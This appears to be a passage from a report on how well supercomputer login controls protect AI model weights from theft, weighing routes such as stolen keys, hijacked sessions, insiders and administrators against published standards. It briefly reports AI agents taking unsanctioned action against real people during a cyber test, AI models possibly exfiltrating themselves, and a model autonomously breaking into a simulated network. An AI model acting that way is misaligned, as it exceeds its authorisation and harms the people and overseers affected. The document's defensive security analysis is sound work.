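ABCI handles commercial users better than the European machines do. A company can apply, identify its staff and give them accounts without needing a university or national electronic identity for each person. Industry users in Europe have struggled to get one. The EuroHPC Federation Platform's passport check is stronger evidence of identity than a Responsible Person's statement, but it currently covers only users who come through that platform.

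Europe has gone further than Japan with federated login. MyAccessID gives a researcher one identifier across many countries, while HPCI does something similar within Japan and ABCI has its own accounts. Europe's wider federation helps protect weights less than it seems to, because in both Europe and Japan, someone with a registered key can connect without going through the university's login.

Requirements for a second login factor vary in both Europe and Japan. LRZ requires one for SSH logins to its supercomputers, according to its *Two-factor Authentication* page, and so does Miyabi. The login instructions for MareNostrum 5, ABCI and Fugaku don't mention one, and neither do LUMI's instructions for ordinary key logins. People run large AI projects on all four machines.

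European and Japanese machines differ most clearly in how long credentials last. Leonardo, Alps and Roihu require short-lived certificates, and newer EuroHPC projects can get them through software from WAYF. HPCI has OAuth tokens, but neither ABCI nor Fugaku gives an expiry date for the SSH keys that users register.

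## Which ways of stealing model weights do these login controls leave open?

European and Japanese centres have worked mainly on verifying who is connecting. But a thief needs only one successful connection to copy a model, and may be an authorised user. The six most important routes to the weights on a public machine are a stolen key, a hijacked session, a compromised home institution, a project member who copies the files, a leaked service credential and an administrator's account. Login controls can work well against a stolen key, but they do much less against the other routes and almost nothing to stop the project member.

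### How long a copy takes

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 140 gigabytes of weights. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, so a 12-hour certificate leaves enough time for 38 copies.

These are ideal rates. Real transfers are slower because other users share the network and disks, but the last column shows that the thief still has plenty of time.

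| What the thief can use | Length | Data at 1 gigabit per second | Complete copies | Slowest connection that finishes one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked key at Karlsruhe | 1 hour | 450 GB | 3 | 311 megabits per second |
| Certificate on Leonardo | 12 hours | 5.4 TB | 38 | 26 megabits per second |
| Certificate on Roihu | 24 hours | 10.8 TB | 77 | 13 megabits per second |

Even these figures overstate the protection that certificates give, because a session can outlast its certificate. A transfer that starts in the certificate's last minute can normally continue after it expires.

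A larger model gives the owner only slightly more time. The 332-billion-parameter model that Japan's National Institute of Informatics is developing would be 664 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and would take about an hour and a half to copy.

### A stolen key

A thief who has only a private key can't log in if the centre requires a second factor or a current certificate. A narrow "from" clause also stops most thieves, because they connect from the wrong address. NIST, the US standards institute, describes multi-factor authentication as "a proven method to mitigate the risk of unauthorized access" in SP 800-223, its 2024 guide to supercomputer security. Centres had good reason to start with these controls, because the intruders of May 2020 relied heavily on stolen keys.

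Some stricter checks don't stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen SSH key. A passport check establishes who opened the account, but not who has a copy of the key now. A university's second factor doesn't protect SSH logins that don't go through the university's login system.

Centres could go further by accepting only hardware-backed keys, which leave no useful file to copy. Karlsruhe's experience suggests the main obstacle is automated work, because a program can't touch the device to approve a login. A centre could still require hardware keys only for the few people who can read a valuable checkpoint.

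### A hijacked session

An intruder who controls a researcher's laptop can wait for the researcher to log in and then take over the session. The login checks don't prevent this, because the key, the code and the source address are all correct. NIST lists session hijacking among the threats to login nodes.

The obvious remedy is to ask for the second factor again during the session, but supercomputing centres rarely do. In *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, a May 2025 draft of NIST's security controls for these machines, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) observe that the time before users must authenticate again is "often set to infinity", because a new prompt can interrupt debugging or a long download. They suggest a screen lock to compensate, which stops somebody who sits down at an unattended laptop but not malicious software already running on it.

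The draft also lets users connect between nodes inside the machine without repeating the second factor, as long as they keep the same identity. This is sensible because a parallel job may connect hundreds of nodes, but it means that an attacker who hijacks one session can reach everything its owner can.

A hardware key makes it harder for an attacker to open new sessions but doesn't protect one that is already open. For a small team with valuable weights, a separate laptop for work on the supercomputer, with no email or unnecessary software, is better protection. Few research groups would accept this inconvenience for ordinary work.

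A centre could also ask for a fresh code before any large download. It would have to apply the rule to every route out of the system, including ordinary SSH sessions, which can also transfer files. It would also need to measure traffic, and Guo and colleagues warn that a supercomputer's data flows can overwhelm standard monitoring tools. They suggest inspecting a copy of the traffic to avoid delaying the original. Because SSH encrypts the contents, the centre would see how much data left but not whether it was model weights or simulation results.

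### A compromised home institution

An intruder who takes over a university's identity provider can falsely confirm that any of its users has logged in and passed a second-factor check. A passport check doesn't stop this, because it was done when the real user registered.

Short-lived certificates don't help much if users get them through their university's login, because an intruder with that login can request a new one every day. Registered keys have a small advantage. On LUMI, an intruder who doesn't use the web interface has to register a new key first, and the account's owner might notice it.

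The best protection is a second factor that the centre issues and checks itself at every login. The design of the EuroHPC Federation Platform is weaker, because the platform would accept a false statement from the user's institution that the user has passed a second factor.

A centre can also email users whenever somebody adds a key to their account, and wait a day before activating the key. This takes little effort, but the email should go to an address outside the university, because an intruder may be able to read the university's mail.

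Guo and colleagues acknowledge that supercomputers have a "far more permissive posture" towards external systems than the rest of an organisation. Centres can hardly avoid this, since they can't inspect thousands of identity providers. But if only five people on a project can read the weights, the centre could require them to use accounts issued by the centre and refuse federated logins for them.

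### A project member who copies the files

No login control can stop a project member from logging in normally and downloading a file they have permission to read. Better identification helps only afterwards, by connecting the account in the logs to a real person, although the prospect of being identified may deter some people.

NIST distinguishes malicious insiders from people who cause harm by accident. In research, accidents are probably much more common. Someone may copy a checkpoint to a laptop for a demonstration, or to a shared folder because a colleague asked. NIST notes that file permissions and operating system limits are often the only boundaries between users. Members of a project group usually all have the same permissions.

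Finding out who copied a model may also be difficult. Guo and colleagues recommend the most detailed logging for the part of the machine that administrators use, followed by the login nodes. They recommend the least for storage and compute nodes, where the logs are enormous and logging can slow the machine down. A centre that follows this advice will have a good record of who logged in but a poorer one of which files they read. A team could ask the centre to log access to a single checkpoint directory, which should add little to the volume of logs.

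*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, goes much further and calls for two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on protected weights. One way to enforce this is to split a cryptographic key so that neither person can decrypt the files alone. This would suit a finished model on a public supercomputer, but not a training run, which saves checkpoints through the night and may have to reload one after a failure when nobody is awake to approve it.

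The same draft counts AI models as possible insiders because they "may attempt to sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves", but it has no specific measures against this yet. The risk has some basis in practice. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported an incident in 2026 in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test.

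### A leaked service credential

A long-lived credential stored by a program can leak through a script, a log or an outside testing service. Second factors and short-lived certificates do little to protect it.

It is more useful to limit what the credential can do, as Karlsruhe does with its command keys, and, where possible, to keep automated programs in a project that doesn't contain the weights.

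Some outside programs run tasks that need the weights, such as testing the latest checkpoint every night. The team can let such a program start the test without letting it read the model. The program's credential permits a single command, which submits a job inside the machine, and the job returns a table of scores. Someone who steals the credential can waste some computing time but can't download the model. Thiergart and colleagues similarly suggest combining results inside a protected area and sending out only what is necessary.

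Centres run privileged programs of their own, such as schedulers and programs that move data between storage systems. NIST points out that these programs act on behalf of users, so an intruder who compromises one may gain extra rights, and users can't prevent this.

### An administrator's account

An administrator can read every project's files, whether the project group has five members or 40. NIST also warns that administrator rights on one compute node may give administrator rights on the whole system, depending on how the centre sets it up.

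Login controls can protect administrators' credentials quite well, because there are few administrators and a centre can impose rules on them that thousands of users would reject. Guo and colleagues recommend a separate gateway to the management systems, on a path that doesn't overlap with users' connections. Administrators should also have a separate, ordinary account, so that they don't run everyday programs with full rights.

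None of this stops an intruder who gains administrator rights through a software flaw, as happened at LRZ in 2020.

Encryption can help, depending on who holds the key. When a centre encrypts a whole file system with one key, the data on a disk removed from the building is protected, but anyone with permission to read a file still gets the decrypted version. NIST recommends encryption for each user or group where possible, because an administrator without the key can't read the files.

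That protects files in storage. A training job has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder with administrator rights on the compute node may then be able to read them from memory. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that decrypt weights only inside the chip and block access from the surrounding computer. They report that even Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully do this, because their memory protection depends on the main processor. The JUWELS Booster uses older A100 chips.

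So encryption is most useful for checkpoints that nobody is training or running. A team can encrypt those before storing them and keep the key off the supercomputer.

### What the evidence from 2026 changes

AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test of whether AI models could break into a simulated company network by themselves. The network had been through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

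The test favoured the model because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result also may not apply to a supercomputer, which runs different software from a company network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the result still led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to say that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

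If an attack on a supercomputer took the same time as the fastest run, the intruder could finish it and copy the 140-gigabyte model in 5 hours and 37 minutes, less than half the life of a 12-hour certificate. The AI Security Institute says its earlier simulations started with the attacker already having access to the network. On a public supercomputer, thousands of people have such access legitimately, and a thief can get it by stealing any one of their logins.

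A centre relies on the operating system to keep its users apart, and AI may make it much easier to find the flaws that let an intruder past it. Login controls would then be more valuable, because an intruder who can't get onto a login node can't look for a flaw there. But they would also be less sufficient, because an intruder who did get on would be more likely to find one.

Attackers may not need a company's permission to use such a model. A company can block dangerous requests to a model on its own servers, but has much less control over one that people download and run themselves. The AI Security Institute found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The institute cautions that these figures don't predict whether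 downloadable models will match the larger jumps closed models made later in 2026.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* had already warned that AI would help attackers who have fewer resources. In it, Nevo called for a national effort to protect American AI systems from the most capable states.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and said that NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected. CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* confirms that the companies haven't disclosed which algorithms are weak, so we can't tell from the announcement whether SSH keys are affected.

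Centres can still consider how quickly they could replace their keys. A centre that issues short-lived certificates already gives users new credentials every day, so it could introduce a new type of key within days once its software supported it. It would also have to replace the certificate authority's own key. A centre with a key portal could delete every key of one type and ask users to register new ones. Replacement would take longest on machines such as MareNostrum 5, where keys are stored in thousands of separate files. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

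### What published standards require

In 2024, the American research organisation RAND published the best-known scale for weight security, the five levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a system at level 1 can withstand amateurs, one at level 3 can withstand crime syndicates or insiders, and one at level 5 can withstand a state that has made it a priority target.

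Login controls address only some of the ways to steal model weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods. *Picking AI's Brain*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, groups them into nine categories, only one of which is compromising existing credentials. Login controls alone also can't bring a machine to level 3, because that level requires protection against insiders.

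The *SL5* draft of March 2026 sets out detailed requirements for level 5. Its imagined attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. NIST's overlay for supercomputers is much more modest. The 2025 draft contains 288 controls and adapts 60 of them to supercomputers, and the final version of May 2026 also adapts 60, according to Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026). European and Japanese centres don't have to follow either document.

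| Requirement | Source | Can a login system meet it? | How it would fit a public supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second factor for all access | Guo and colleagues | Yes | Well; some centres already require it |
| Another second factor when a user changes identity inside the machine | Guo and colleagues | Yes | Well; it affects few users |
| Separate path for administrators | Guo and colleagues | Partly | Well; ordinary users wouldn't notice |
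| Clearing AI chips' memory between users | Guo and colleagues | No | Well |
| Two people to approve sensitive operations on weights | Thiergart and colleagues | No | For finished models only |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Thiergart and colleagues | No | Only in a separate part of the machine |
| Only tested and signed code near the weights | Thiergart and colleagues | No | Badly; researchers constantly change their programs |
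| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Thiergart and colleagues | No | Badly for thousands of students and visitors |
| No connection to outside networks | Thiergart and colleagues | No | Not at all; users log in over the internet |

Ordinary key logins on LUMI and logins on MareNostrum 5, ABCI and Fugaku don't appear to meet even the first requirement. This is the clearest gap between the machines and a published standard, and a centre can close it with technology that other centres have used for years.

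The project member could still copy the model even if the computer met all of NIST's requirements. NIST's 2025 draft overlay omits two-person approval and the control for preventing data theft, although both are in NIST's general catalogue and the *SL5* draft uses both. NIST wrote the overlay for ordinary research machines, where hindering large transfers would disrupt most people's work.

The *SL5* draft contains almost nothing about how people log in. Its one control for identification and authentication requires AI chips to prove their identity to each other before exchanging data. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and leaves ordinary logins to existing standards. Leaving them out also suggests that the draft treats buildings, chips and staff as harder problems than passwords when defending against the most capable attackers.

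*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's approach from weights to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It notes that some of this knowledge can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Login controls protect it even less than they protect weights, because much of it is in people's heads.

### When the weights will be public anyway

Many national projects publish their models, and the *Security* talk sets open weights aside as "a whole other situation". Strict controls on reading a published model would only make it harder to use.

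The argument also partly applies before publication. A criminal who wants a capable model can download GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro for free, and would probably gain little from an unfinished national model. If someone leaks a checkpoint a month before its planned release, the developers may suffer only embarrassment.

Secrecy matters more in three cases. Some checkpoints are never meant for release, perhaps because they predate the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Some versions are restricted for good reason, such as a model adapted with patients' records, which might reveal part of what it learned. Other models belong to companies that want to sell access to them. A leak could destroy most of such a model's value, and the centre would then find it harder to attract other companies.

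Open publication makes it more important to protect models from tampering, because thousands of people will download and trust a checkpoint that an intruder could have changed before its release. Login controls help prevent tampering as well as theft, since the intruder has to get in first. NIST suggests computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each file and using it later to check that the file hasn't changed. Guo and colleagues consider regular checks of an entire supercomputer file system infeasible, but a single model is small enough to check. The developers should store the hashes separately from the model, because an intruder with administrator rights could replace both if they were kept together.

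I would therefore expect most national language-model projects to need protection against tampering more than they need secrecy.

### What tighter access would cost

Public supercomputers are useful because many people can use them. NIST observes that researchers may value security only as long as it doesn't noticeably slow the machine or their work. A centre that makes access difficult will lose some users to commercial clouds and exclude others who can't afford those clouds.

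A second factor takes users little time by this standard. If each of LUMI's 7,000 users logged in on 220 days a year and spent 15 seconds on a code each time, they would spend about 6,400 hours a year in total, roughly the working time of four people. The true figure should be lower, because many users log in much less often. Changing automated programs would take additional work, but that seems worthwhile to make most stolen keys useless.

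A strict hardware limit on outgoing data would also obstruct ordinary research. If a centre set the limit so that copying the 140-gigabyte model took a year, data could leave at only about 36 kilobits per second, about the speed of an old dial-up modem. A climate scientist would then need seven years to download one terabyte of results. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the protected model is much larger than everything that has to leave. On a public supercomputer, the data that has to leave is usually much larger than the model.

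Vetting users would also do harm, because background checks might take months and would most affect foreign students and short-term visitors, whom public supercomputers are partly meant to serve. Export rules already exclude some of these people.

But a centre can treat users differently. NIST advises against "one size fits all" security and notes that one machine may have to enforce several policies at once. Arrhenius has a separate partition for sensitive data. A centre could create one for unreleased weights, with its own login nodes, compulsory hardware keys and a low limit on downloads. Testers could still query the model through a server, because querying needs very little bandwidth.

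The five engineers who train the model would have slower downloads and more rules to follow, while other users would notice no change. The centre would have to buy or set aside AI chips for these engineers, and the chips might sit idle when the protected project had no jobs to run. That is hard to justify for a model that its developers plan to publish in three months, but a company with a model to sell could reasonably pay for it.
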